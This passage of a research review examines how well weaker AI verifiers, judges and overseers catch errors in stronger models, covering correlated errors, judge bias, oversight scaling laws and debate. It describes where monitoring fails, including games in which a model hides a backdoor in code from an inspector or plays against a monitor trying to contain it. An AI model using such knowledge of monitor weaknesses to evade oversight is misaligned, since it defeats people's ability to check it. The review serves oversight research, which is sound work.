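The models in *Variation in Verification* are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Qwen3 models from 2025. The researchers repeated parts of the study with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These two also caught fewer errors as the targets got stronger, although the decline was less steep. Unlike the other verifiers, they caught more errors on easier problems. The main trends also held for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and when the prompt told the verifier to solve the problem before judging.

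No one seems to have repeated the full 15-model comparison on 2026 models. Iyengar's replication used samples that others had already released, some from models as old as Llama 3 8B.

Other recent work makes it less clear that judging ability follows general ability. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most models approved nearly everything, and a high Elo rating did not predict a high rate of catching errors. Elo ratings usually measure how often people prefer a model's answers to another model's, so this doesn't contradict the finding that models judge better on problems they can solve. But it does mean an operator shouldn't choose a verifier by its leaderboard rank.

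Verifiers also differ in whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that language models mostly lean towards accepting answers. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

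When the newest models write programs to check solutions, the programs often reject valid ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, write programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The catch rates ranged from 79% to 96%, but the programs accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions. On one type of task, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every deliberate attempt to cheat but accepted only 23% of valid solutions. This is likely because the writer of a checking program has to anticipate every acceptable way of doing the task, whereas a judge can follow the solution in front of it. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but its programs were still far from perfect. These results neither confirm nor refute the 2025 findings, because they concern a different kind of checking, but they show that checking remains difficult for models far more capable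 than GPT-4o.

### Better judgements in the hidden states

A weak verifier may also detect more about an answer than its written verdict shows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* that evaluating a response takes much less capacity than writing one, and that small models already represent most of the information they need to do it.

The researchers collected Llama-3-8B's responses to school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, rated each response from 1 to 5 on logic, factual accuracy, fluency and two other qualities. Four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, then read the same responses and rating instructions. The researchers averaged each small model's hidden states over the text and trained simple classifiers to predict DeepSeek's ratings from these averages, instead of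 relying on the ratings that the small models wrote.

On most tasks, the classifiers beat the same models' written ratings by more than 20 points on the F1 score, which combines the share of target cases found with the share of picks that are right. They scored 80 to 90% at separating good responses from poor ones, but only about 50 to 60% at predicting the exact rating. Fewer than 100 training examples per rating were usually enough. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 8-billion-parameter one.

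However, the classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on DeepSeek's ratings, while the small models that wrote verdicts were not. The researchers partly addressed this by fine-tuning the smallest model on the same data. The classifiers still did better, but there may have been too few examples to test fine-tuning fairly. Reading the hidden states added little for the checker that Hayes and colleagues had already trained on graded answers. Much of the 20-point gain may therefore come from training the judge, and less from knowledge that a trained judge could not express.

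The result is limited evidence about catching errors because the labels record DeepSeek's opinion, not whether the answer was correct. A classifier could reproduce DeepSeek's mistakes and still score well. One of the five qualities, fluency, also has little to do with correctness. The responses came from an 8-billion-parameter model, no larger than the largest of the four judges, so the experiment did not test whether a small model's hidden states register the consistent, well-argued errors of a much stronger model.

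## What if both models make the same mistake?

If a weak verifier only solves the problem itself and flags every answer that differs from its own, it misses a wrong answer only when it gives the same one. How many errors it misses therefore depends on how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

### A checker that flags every disagreement

Let a be the weak model's accuracy on the questions that the target gets right, and let s be the share of the target's errors on which the weak model gives the same wrong answer. When the target is right, the two answers differ if the weak model is wrong, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − a. When the target is wrong, the two answers differ unless the weak model gives the same wrong answer, so the catch rate is 1 − s.

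For the AUROC, the checker ranks a wrong answer and a correct one properly if it flags only the wrong one, which happens with probability (1 − s)a. If it flags both or neither, the tie counts as half. Adding these up gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-s)a + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-s)(1-a) + sa\big] = \frac{a+1-s}{2}$$

This falls below 0.5 when s is greater than a. The weak model then agrees with the target more often on wrong answers than on correct ones, so agreement becomes evidence of an error.

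Suppose a target with 90% accuracy answers 1,000 questions, and the weak model has a = 0.65.

| | No shared errors (s = 0) | Half of the errors shared (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Correct answers flagged, out of 900 | 315 | 315 |
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.575 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 14% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 0% | 8% |

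In both cases, flagged answers are wrong more often than the target's answers overall, 10% of which are wrong. But overruling the target on every disagreement would mean using the weak model's answers throughout, which would cut accuracy from 90% to 68.5% at best. Doing so would improve accuracy only if the weak model were more accurate overall.

### How often do models give the same wrong answer?

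*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards. The data from Stanford's HELM included 71 models and four-option questions. The data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

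These rates are upper limits on s, because the weak model will get some of the target's errors right. Kim and colleagues also report that, on both leaderboards, a typical pair of models from different companies agreed on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. This is a lower limit on s, because the target got only some of those questions wrong. For two equally accurate models, the two figures together imply that s was about 0.34 on HELM and 0.30 on Hugging Face. A weaker checker would miss more of the questions the target misses, which pushes s towards the upper limit.

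In the same paper, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others overrated models less accurate than that judge and underrated models more accurate than it. In the worked example with s = 0.5, the 90% accurate target would score only 63.5% against the weak model's answers.

A more recent paper, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), compared stronger models, but on only 46 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. It took each model's most common answer over repeated attempts. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those. GPT-4.1 also matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Wrong answers would match 27 to 38% of the time by chance, and the Opus result could plausibly be luck (p = 0.07).

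Sonnet answered about 63% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 about 48%, so GPT-4.1 is an example of a weaker checker. Sonnet made roughly 17 errors and GPT-4.1 shared 10 of them, so s was about 0.59. GPT-4.1 was right on about 19 of the 29 questions that Sonnet got right, so a was about 0.66. Flagging their disagreements would have had an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing. The same estimate for Opus is 0.62. Different results on just two or three questions would change these figures noticeably, but they show that the s = 0.5 column is plausible.

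Shared errors are rarer when there are many ways to be wrong. Gorbett and Jana found an AUROC of 0.898 for simple disagreement on school mathematics, which by the formula means a − s was about 0.80. Since a can't exceed 1, s was at most about 0.20. On MMLU, where a wrong answer can only be one of three letters, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.49. Yes-or-no questions are the worst case, because two models that both answer wrongly must give the same answer. Gorbett and Jana's second models were at least as accurate as the targets, so a weaker checker could share more errors than theirs did.

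A single tempting wrong option has a similar effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Across 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) missed, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, which is what random choice would produce, to 100%.

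Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't share a misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, because the outcomes are the same for both.

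### Wrong answer keys

Some shared errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong because the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to search seven benchmarks for questions with wrong keys. Stronger models usually match the key more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often on a question, the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer.

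However, GPT-5.4 decided which answer keys were wrong after reading several strong models' judgements. If all the strong models shared a misconception, it would look the same as a wrong answer key, so the method can't fully separate the two.

Wrong answer keys matter most when the target is very accurate. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that GSM8K and three other benchmarks had more mislabeled or badly written questions than frontier models had reported errors. If all of a target's apparent errors came from wrong keys, the weak model would agree with those answers about as often as with the target's other correct answers. Then s would be about equal to a, and the checker's AUROC would be about 0.5 however good it was. A low AUROC on an almost solved benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that the checker is bad.

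They can't explain most of the agreement on HELM, though, where a typical model missed more than a quarter of the questions. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) also inspected the six GPQA questions, out of 198, on which four models from different developers all gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in a different format. Liu counts the other four as real errors, though in one the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram. But the models did share some real misconceptions. On a question about a particle accelerator, all four counted the revolutions in the same mistaken way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536.

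### Do judges favor models like themselves?

A judge that reads the target's answer has more to go on than the simple disagreement checker, but similarity still seems to affect its verdicts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a metric they call CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

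The observed agreement c_obs is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For a question with options o, this is the sum of p₁(o)p₂(o), and the metric averages it over all questions. The expected agreement c_exp is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p̄₁ and p̄₂, and every question has n options, then

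$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and 1 means complete agreement.

CAPA rises both when models find the same questions hard and when they choose the same wrong answers, but only the second makes disagreement useless as a signal. If the questions in the worked example have four options, each model puts all its probability on one answer, and the weak model is right 60% of the time overall, expected agreement is 55.3%. With s = 0.5, the models agree on 63.5% of the questions and CAPA is 0.18. With s = 0, they never give the same wrong answer, but they still agree on 58.5% of the questions and CAPA is 0.07. It stays above zero because the weak model is right on 65% of the questions that the target gets right but only 15% of those it gets wrong.

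Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from a set of 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. They calculated how similar the models were from their answers to the multiple-choice version. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

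Much of the 0.84 correlation may reflect accuracy, since more accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was generally highest for the small judges. The control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges were marking free text. The study also can't show that similarity causes the higher marks. To test that, the researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. Still, the result held for all nine judges, as one would expect if judges approve mistakes they would have made themselves.

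### Are errors becoming more alike?

The same researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar errors on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their simpler measure. On HELM, when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, a pair gave the same wrong answer 5.5 percentage points more often. When both models came from the same company, the increase was only about 2 points.

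*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that these baselines wrongly treat all questions as interchangeable. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail together even if they haven't influenced one another or learned the same misconceptions. Much of the excess correlation disappeared when the analysis accounted for each question's difficulty. But Goel and colleagues had found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, so it is still unclear how much of the trend comes from difficulty.

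This dispute doesn't change s for an overseer with a particular pair of models, but it does affect what the overseer can do about s. If the questions cause the errors, switching to a checker from another developer won't help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Liu found a small difference, with an average error correlation of 0.47 between model families and 0.52 within a family.

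### When shared difficulty helps

A surrogate's uncertainty is useful only because the same questions are hard for weak and strong models. The disagreement checker, however, relies on the weak model not repeating the target's mistakes. To compare these two conditions, let w be the share of the target's errors on which the weak model is also wrong, and let m be the chance that the two wrong answers match. The share of the target's errors that the weak model repeats is then s = wm.

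In both columns of the table, the target model is 90% accurate and the weak model is 60% accurate. Their successes are unrelated in the left column, while in the right column they tend to fail on the same questions. The idealised surrogate is confident exactly when its own answer is right, so its AUROC is (a + w)/2.

| | Unrelated successes (a = 0.60, w = 0.40) | Shared difficulty (a = 0.65, w = 0.85) |
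|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Disagreement, wrong answers never match | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Disagreement, wrong answers match 60% of the time | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement, wrong answers always match | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When both models find the same questions hard, the surrogate goes from useless to fairly good. The disagreement checker performs almost as well as before if the models' wrong answers differ, as they mostly do in mathematics, but much worse if they match. On yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match, the checker does worse than chance.

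There is little direct evidence for this trade-off. Gorbett and Jana describe one case on TriviaQA in which Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is below chance, while Qwen's general uncertainty reached 0.77. Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to gaps in knowledge that both models share. Wording may be a better explanation, because Qwen's perplexity also fell below chance when it checked OLMo-3-7B (0.47), while simple disagreement between those two models scored 0.85.

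An operator with a few hundred graded answers can estimate a, w and m for a given pair of models and type of question. If the weak model usually fails where the target fails and tends to give the same wrong answer, its low confidence will predict the target's errors better than its disagreement with the target will.

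## Does accuracy fall as the capability gap grows?

An operator who has measured how well a weak model checks one model's answers would like to know how well it will check a stronger model's. If checking accuracy depended only on the capability gap, results from pairs of small models would also apply to pairs of large models with the same gap. Whether this holds depends partly on how the gap is measured.

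### Size, accuracy or Elo?

The simplest measures of the capability gap are the number of parameters and the amount of computing power used in training. Neither accounts for improvements in training methods, which can make a newer model better despite being smaller. Qwen2.5-72B is larger than Qwen3-32B but worse at mathematics, and it caught 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors. This result shows that a large model can be a poor checker of a smaller one if the gap is measured by size, but it is evidence that weaker models struggle to check stronger ones if the gap is measured by accuracy.

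Accuracy on the task itself is usually more relevant, but percentage points are a poor scale near 100%. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of them. Log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), reflect this difference better. On that scale, the first improvement is 0.41 and the second is 2.40.

Elo ratings, such as those from the website Chatbot Arena, cover many kinds of request, but they also reflect taste because they are based on which answers people prefer.

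Measuring the gap also requires choosing which skills to compare, because the target has to solve problems and the checker has to judge answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, scores each model in its own role and subtracts the log odds of the target's accuracy from the log odds of the judge's AUROC. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures each judge's accuracy on the topic before the debate starts and keeps the debating model fixed, so all the variation in the gap comes from the judges. The paper doesn't report the debater's accuracy, because defending a false claim takes other skills, such as persuasiveness.

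### A stronger target changes several things at once

A strong target makes fewer errors than a weak one, and this alone changes many of a checker's usual scores, not just the share of its flags that are right. Comparing those scores across the two targets is therefore not a fair test of the gap. The table adds three other scores for the earlier example of a checker with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

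| | Target 70% accurate | Target 97% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 87% | 90% |
| Accuracy gained by keeping only approved answers | 21 points | 2 points |

A researcher could report that checking stays the same, gets slightly easier or gets much harder, depending on which row they use. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the measure in the last row verifier gain. It is a good guide to how much a system improves by generating answers until the verifier accepts one, but it can't exceed the target's error rate, so it has to shrink as the target's accuracy approaches 100%.

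A stronger model's remaining errors also tend to be on harder questions, which is why *Variation in Verification* compared targets on the same problems. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, whichever model made them. If 60% of a weak target's errors are on easy questions, the checker catches 64% of them overall. If only 10% of a strong target's errors are on easy questions, it catches 44%, a drop of 20 points even though errors on questions of the same difficulty are no harder to catch.

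*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested judges on deliberately flawed answers that GPT-4o had written, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers to 200 of the same questions, with the same types of error. Every judge did worse on Claude's answers, by 17.8 points on average, although GPT-4o had rated the two sets as equally subtle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the more capable writer, so the wider capability gap could explain the drop, but a test with only two writers can't separate the effect of ability from that of style. The judges' ranking hardly changed, which suggests that their relative scores are more reliable than their absolute scores.

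Similarity between the models also complicates the results, because researchers often vary the gap by using several sizes of model from one family. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, stronger verifiers accepted more wrong answers from their own family than weaker verifiers did, but slightly fewer from other families. A study of only one family could therefore conclude that improving a verifier makes it miss more errors.

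A wide gap may even help, because a weak checker may repeat fewer of a strong model's mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and open ones, much lower than among frontier judges. However, part of the low correlation probably comes from extra mistakes that only the weak model makes.

### Early evidence from written critiques

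*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) varied the capability of both the model giving an answer and the model criticising it. The researchers trained five OpenAI models of differing capability to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. For instance, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. The models' original training data differed, so the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted human-written examples of the tasks, not by size.

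Human labelers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. The best models may simply have made fewer mistakes, so the researchers also paired every critic model with every summariser, using only summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw. A given critic produced helpful critiques less often as the summariser improved, while stronger critics did better on the same model's summaries. Stronger models also did better at criticising their own summaries, so critics improved faster than summaries became harder to criticise.

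An overseer should expect accuracy to fall if the target model improves while the checker stays the same, but upgrading both might improve checking. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think the improvement they saw was a fundamental trend, and their results on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting were less consistent. They also didn't know whether the improvement would persist under reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error.

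The results are harder to interpret because the labelers themselves can miss flaws. In a related experiment, labelers found flaws in 54% of a model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when they could read critiques written by a model. Some of the extra complaints may have been trivial or wrong, but the labelers were clearly missing real flaws too. When people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw, labelers found it 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. If labelers missed more flaws in the strongest models' summaries, the true effect of the capability gap would be larger than the measured effect.

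The same paper proposes a better way to compare checkers across targets. Each checker chooses between two answers to the same question, and the researchers measure how much better the chosen answers are than average. A checker therefore gets no credit for merely recognising hard questions. The base-rate problem partly remains, because two answers from a very accurate target seldom differ in quality.

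### Oversight as a rated game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the most direct attempt to find a law. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and had up to 14 models play both roles in four games:

- Mafia is a party game in which five players try to identify a hidden opponent.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is right.
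- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program.
- Wargames is a role-played scenario in which a monitor tries to contain an AI system and a third model narrates.

Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer (E_G) and one as the overseen model (E_H). The researchers chose the ratings that best matched the observed win rates under the standard formula from chess,

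$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The overseer has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal, 24% when its rating is 200 points lower, and about 9% when it is 400 points lower.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To connect them to general ability g, for which they used Chatbot Arena ratings, the researchers proposed a line with a plateau at each end:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

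Below a general ability of g₁, a model is too weak to play the game at all. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds m points of skill at the game. Above g₂, extra ability doesn't help, just as it doesn't help someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

The researchers first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, levelling off once the programs had found this strategy. The fit was worse among the weaker models, possibly because Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like.

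### Slopes matter more than the gap

A gap of 400 points in general ability doesn't necessarily mean a 400-point deficit in the game. On the sloping part of the curves, write the overseer's rating as b_G + m_G g and the overseen model's as b_H + m_H g. If the overseer has general ability g and the target is ahead by Δ, the overseer's deficit is

$$E_H - E_G = (b_H - b_G) + (m_H - m_G)\,g + m_H\,\Delta$$

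The effect of a wider capability gap depends on which model has changed. If the target improves while the overseer stays the same, the overseer loses m_H points relative to the target for each point added to the gap. If the two start evenly matched and the target then gains 400 points, the overseer's chance of success falls to 9% with m_H = 1 and to 36% with m_H = 0.25. With m_H = 0, it stays at 50% however large the gap. If the overseer gets weaker while the target stays the same, the overseer loses m_G points for each point added to the gap.

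Because of the middle term, the same gap gives different odds for a pair of weak models and a pair of strong ones unless the two slopes are equal, so a rule based only on the gap would fail. The fitted slopes differed in all four games. Ability helped overseers more than their opponents in Mafia, but helped opponents more in Backdoor Code. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but hardly any better at defeating oversight. This is partly by design in Debate, because making both debaters stronger also improves the argument for the true side.

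Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to finding errors in an answer, but its steep slope is misleading about how hard those errors are to find. Stronger models succeeded more often mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. The overseer was no less likely to spot a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. These flaws were deliberate and simpler than most real ones, so the result doesn't contradict the fall in catch rates for unintentional mathematical mistakes.

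### Chains of overseers

If one large gap is too hard to oversee, several small ones might be easier. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain does is the product of the separate chances:

$$P_{\text{chain}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

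If five steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time. Adding steps therefore helps only if the smaller gaps raise each step's chance of success enough to make up for the extra steps. The table shows this tradeoff for a total gap of 800 points, with both slopes equal to 1. In the right column, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when the two models have the same general ability.

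| Steps | No advantage for the overseer | 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

A chain is useful mainly when overseers would beat equally capable opponents. Four steps then work much better than one large step, though the chain still fails two times out of three. Without that advantage, each added step makes failure more likely.

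For their own games, Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to choose the best number of steps for each gap. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

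These percentages are rough extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is almost 50% wider than the largest gap the researchers could observe. They assumed that the lines continue without reaching a plateau. They also assumed that the steps are independent, but one flaw in a checking method could affect every step. The Debate data are also limited to 20 questions from each of four datasets.

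### Is there a single law?

In some models of checking, the gap doesn't appear at all. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models the kind of judge that approves only answers matching its own. If it solves a question with probability c, there are k possible answers, and its mistakes are spread evenly and unrelated to the target's, its AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right]$$

With four options and c = 0.6, the AUROC is 0.73 whether the target is 65% or 99% accurate. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. If a strong target fails mostly on questions that the judge solves only 20% of the time, and c is still 0.6 on the other questions, the AUROC falls to 0.67.

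Experiments that find no effect of the gap also need careful interpretation. Gorbett and Jana found no correlation between the accuracy gap and the AUROC of cross-model perplexity on MMLU or GSM8K, but on TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63 (p = 0.03). Pairs with large gaps there had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with small gaps. The checker was never less accurate than the target model, so a larger gap meant a bigger lead for the checker.

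*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary judges become clearly less accurate as AI agents become more sophisticated, but its figures are less consistent. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Qwen agents with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters correctly 62%, 60%, 53% and 57% of the time, but it scored 72% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable agent. The verdicts treated as correct came from a vote of three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so they may be wrong most often where judging is hardest.

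The effect of the capability gap can also depend on what the judge reads. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared a 35-billion-parameter judge with a 122-billion-parameter judge at marking programming answers by a 122-billion-parameter model. Both judges read the same transcripts. When the transcripts included only the model that wrote the answer, the larger judge scored 0.11 to 0.14 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also included a critic, the two judges scored almost the same.

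These results don't support a single law. The best-supported finding is that an untrained verifier that reads a model's reasoning catches a smaller share of the errors when the target improves and the verifier stays the same. Qwen2.5-72B's catch rate, for example, fell from 68% to 17%. The gap alone doesn't seem to explain this drop, because a better verifier should then have made up much of the loss, and GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a 7-billion-parameter model on the strongest targets. When models train against a judge, Wang's results suggest that the judge's own skill may matter more than the gap. The formula of Engels and colleagues can describe both patterns by giving the two sides different slopes, but it can't predict the pattern for a new task because researchers have to measure the slopes for each task.

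### Gaps that remain untested

Most of the evidence, including the 15-model comparison of targets and verifiers, comes from models that are now old or small. The strongest model in the oversight games was a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025. Wang's judges had at most 8 billion parameters, and only one was smaller than the model it judged. That judge had 39% as many parameters but solved nearly as many problems (58.5% compared with 61%), so even this pair provides little evidence about a checker that is clearly less able.

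None of these studies tests weaker checkers of several strengths on the frontier models of late 2026. The small checker that Hayes and colleagues trained on recent models' answers shows that a checker can make useful predictions despite a very wide gap in size. But its AUROC is a single figure for seven targets combined, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with the gap. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same checkers on targets of increasing strength and compare the checkers' catch rates on the same questions.

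It is difficult to measure how well a checker catches the best models' errors because these models make so few on ordinary tests. A model with 97% accuracy gets only 30 of 1,000 questions wrong. If a checker catches half of those, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 32% to 68%, too wide to detect anything but a steep decline. Some of the 30 may also be mistakes in the answer key. Harder questions would produce more errors, but few people can write reliable answers to questions that the strongest models get wrong. Computer-checked proofs and programs with thorough tests avoid some of this difficulty, but they cover only a small part of what an overseer might need to check.

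## What helps a weaker model check a stronger one?

When a target model improves, an unaided verifier catches a smaller share of its errors, and replacing the verifier with a more capable one may not help much. An overseer can also give the verifier more information, such as a critic's note on which line of a program looks wrong, or a document containing a fact the verifier never learned.

### Adding a critic

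In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI models debate a question in front of a weaker judge, on the theory that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent.

Debate did best in early experiments where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit may have come from quoting it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge has the same information as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller there, and judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own.

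In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for the conditions under which debate helps. In their version, a proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic, the same model in a different role, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker judge then rules on whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it considers false.

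The table compares debate with consultancy for five pairs of models. The score is macro-F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (proposer, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked for itself (consultancy, debate) |
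|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better under consultancy, so about half the original gain depended on the prompt. In the first three pairs, debate raised the judge's catch rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its false-alarm rate roughly unchanged. A good critic gives the judge something specific to test, such as an input that should make the program fail.

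Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must test the criticism instead of just repeating it. The two unsuccessful pairs met neither condition. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the Qwen3.5-35B critic was only 0.7 points better. Both judges also did much less checking of their own when they had a critic.

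Being better at checking than at solving isn't enough for the critic. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking, with solving rates of 60 to 74% and checking rates of 76 to 91%.

Because the two conditions held or failed together in every pair, the experiment can't show whether the second matters on its own. The lack of the first would be enough to explain both failures, since a critic with no better judgement than the judge can do little to help even a diligent judge. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But an operator with some graded answers can easily test the first condition in advance.

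In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so an operator who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. The judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, and no one had told these critics to deceive. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, as one might expect when the critic and the proposer are the same model and may share blind spots.

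Further rounds of argument rarely changed the judges' verdicts, which were the same after the opening statements as after the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. For checking a finished answer, one critique can therefore replace a debate and takes less compute, though longer debates may still be useful for training models.
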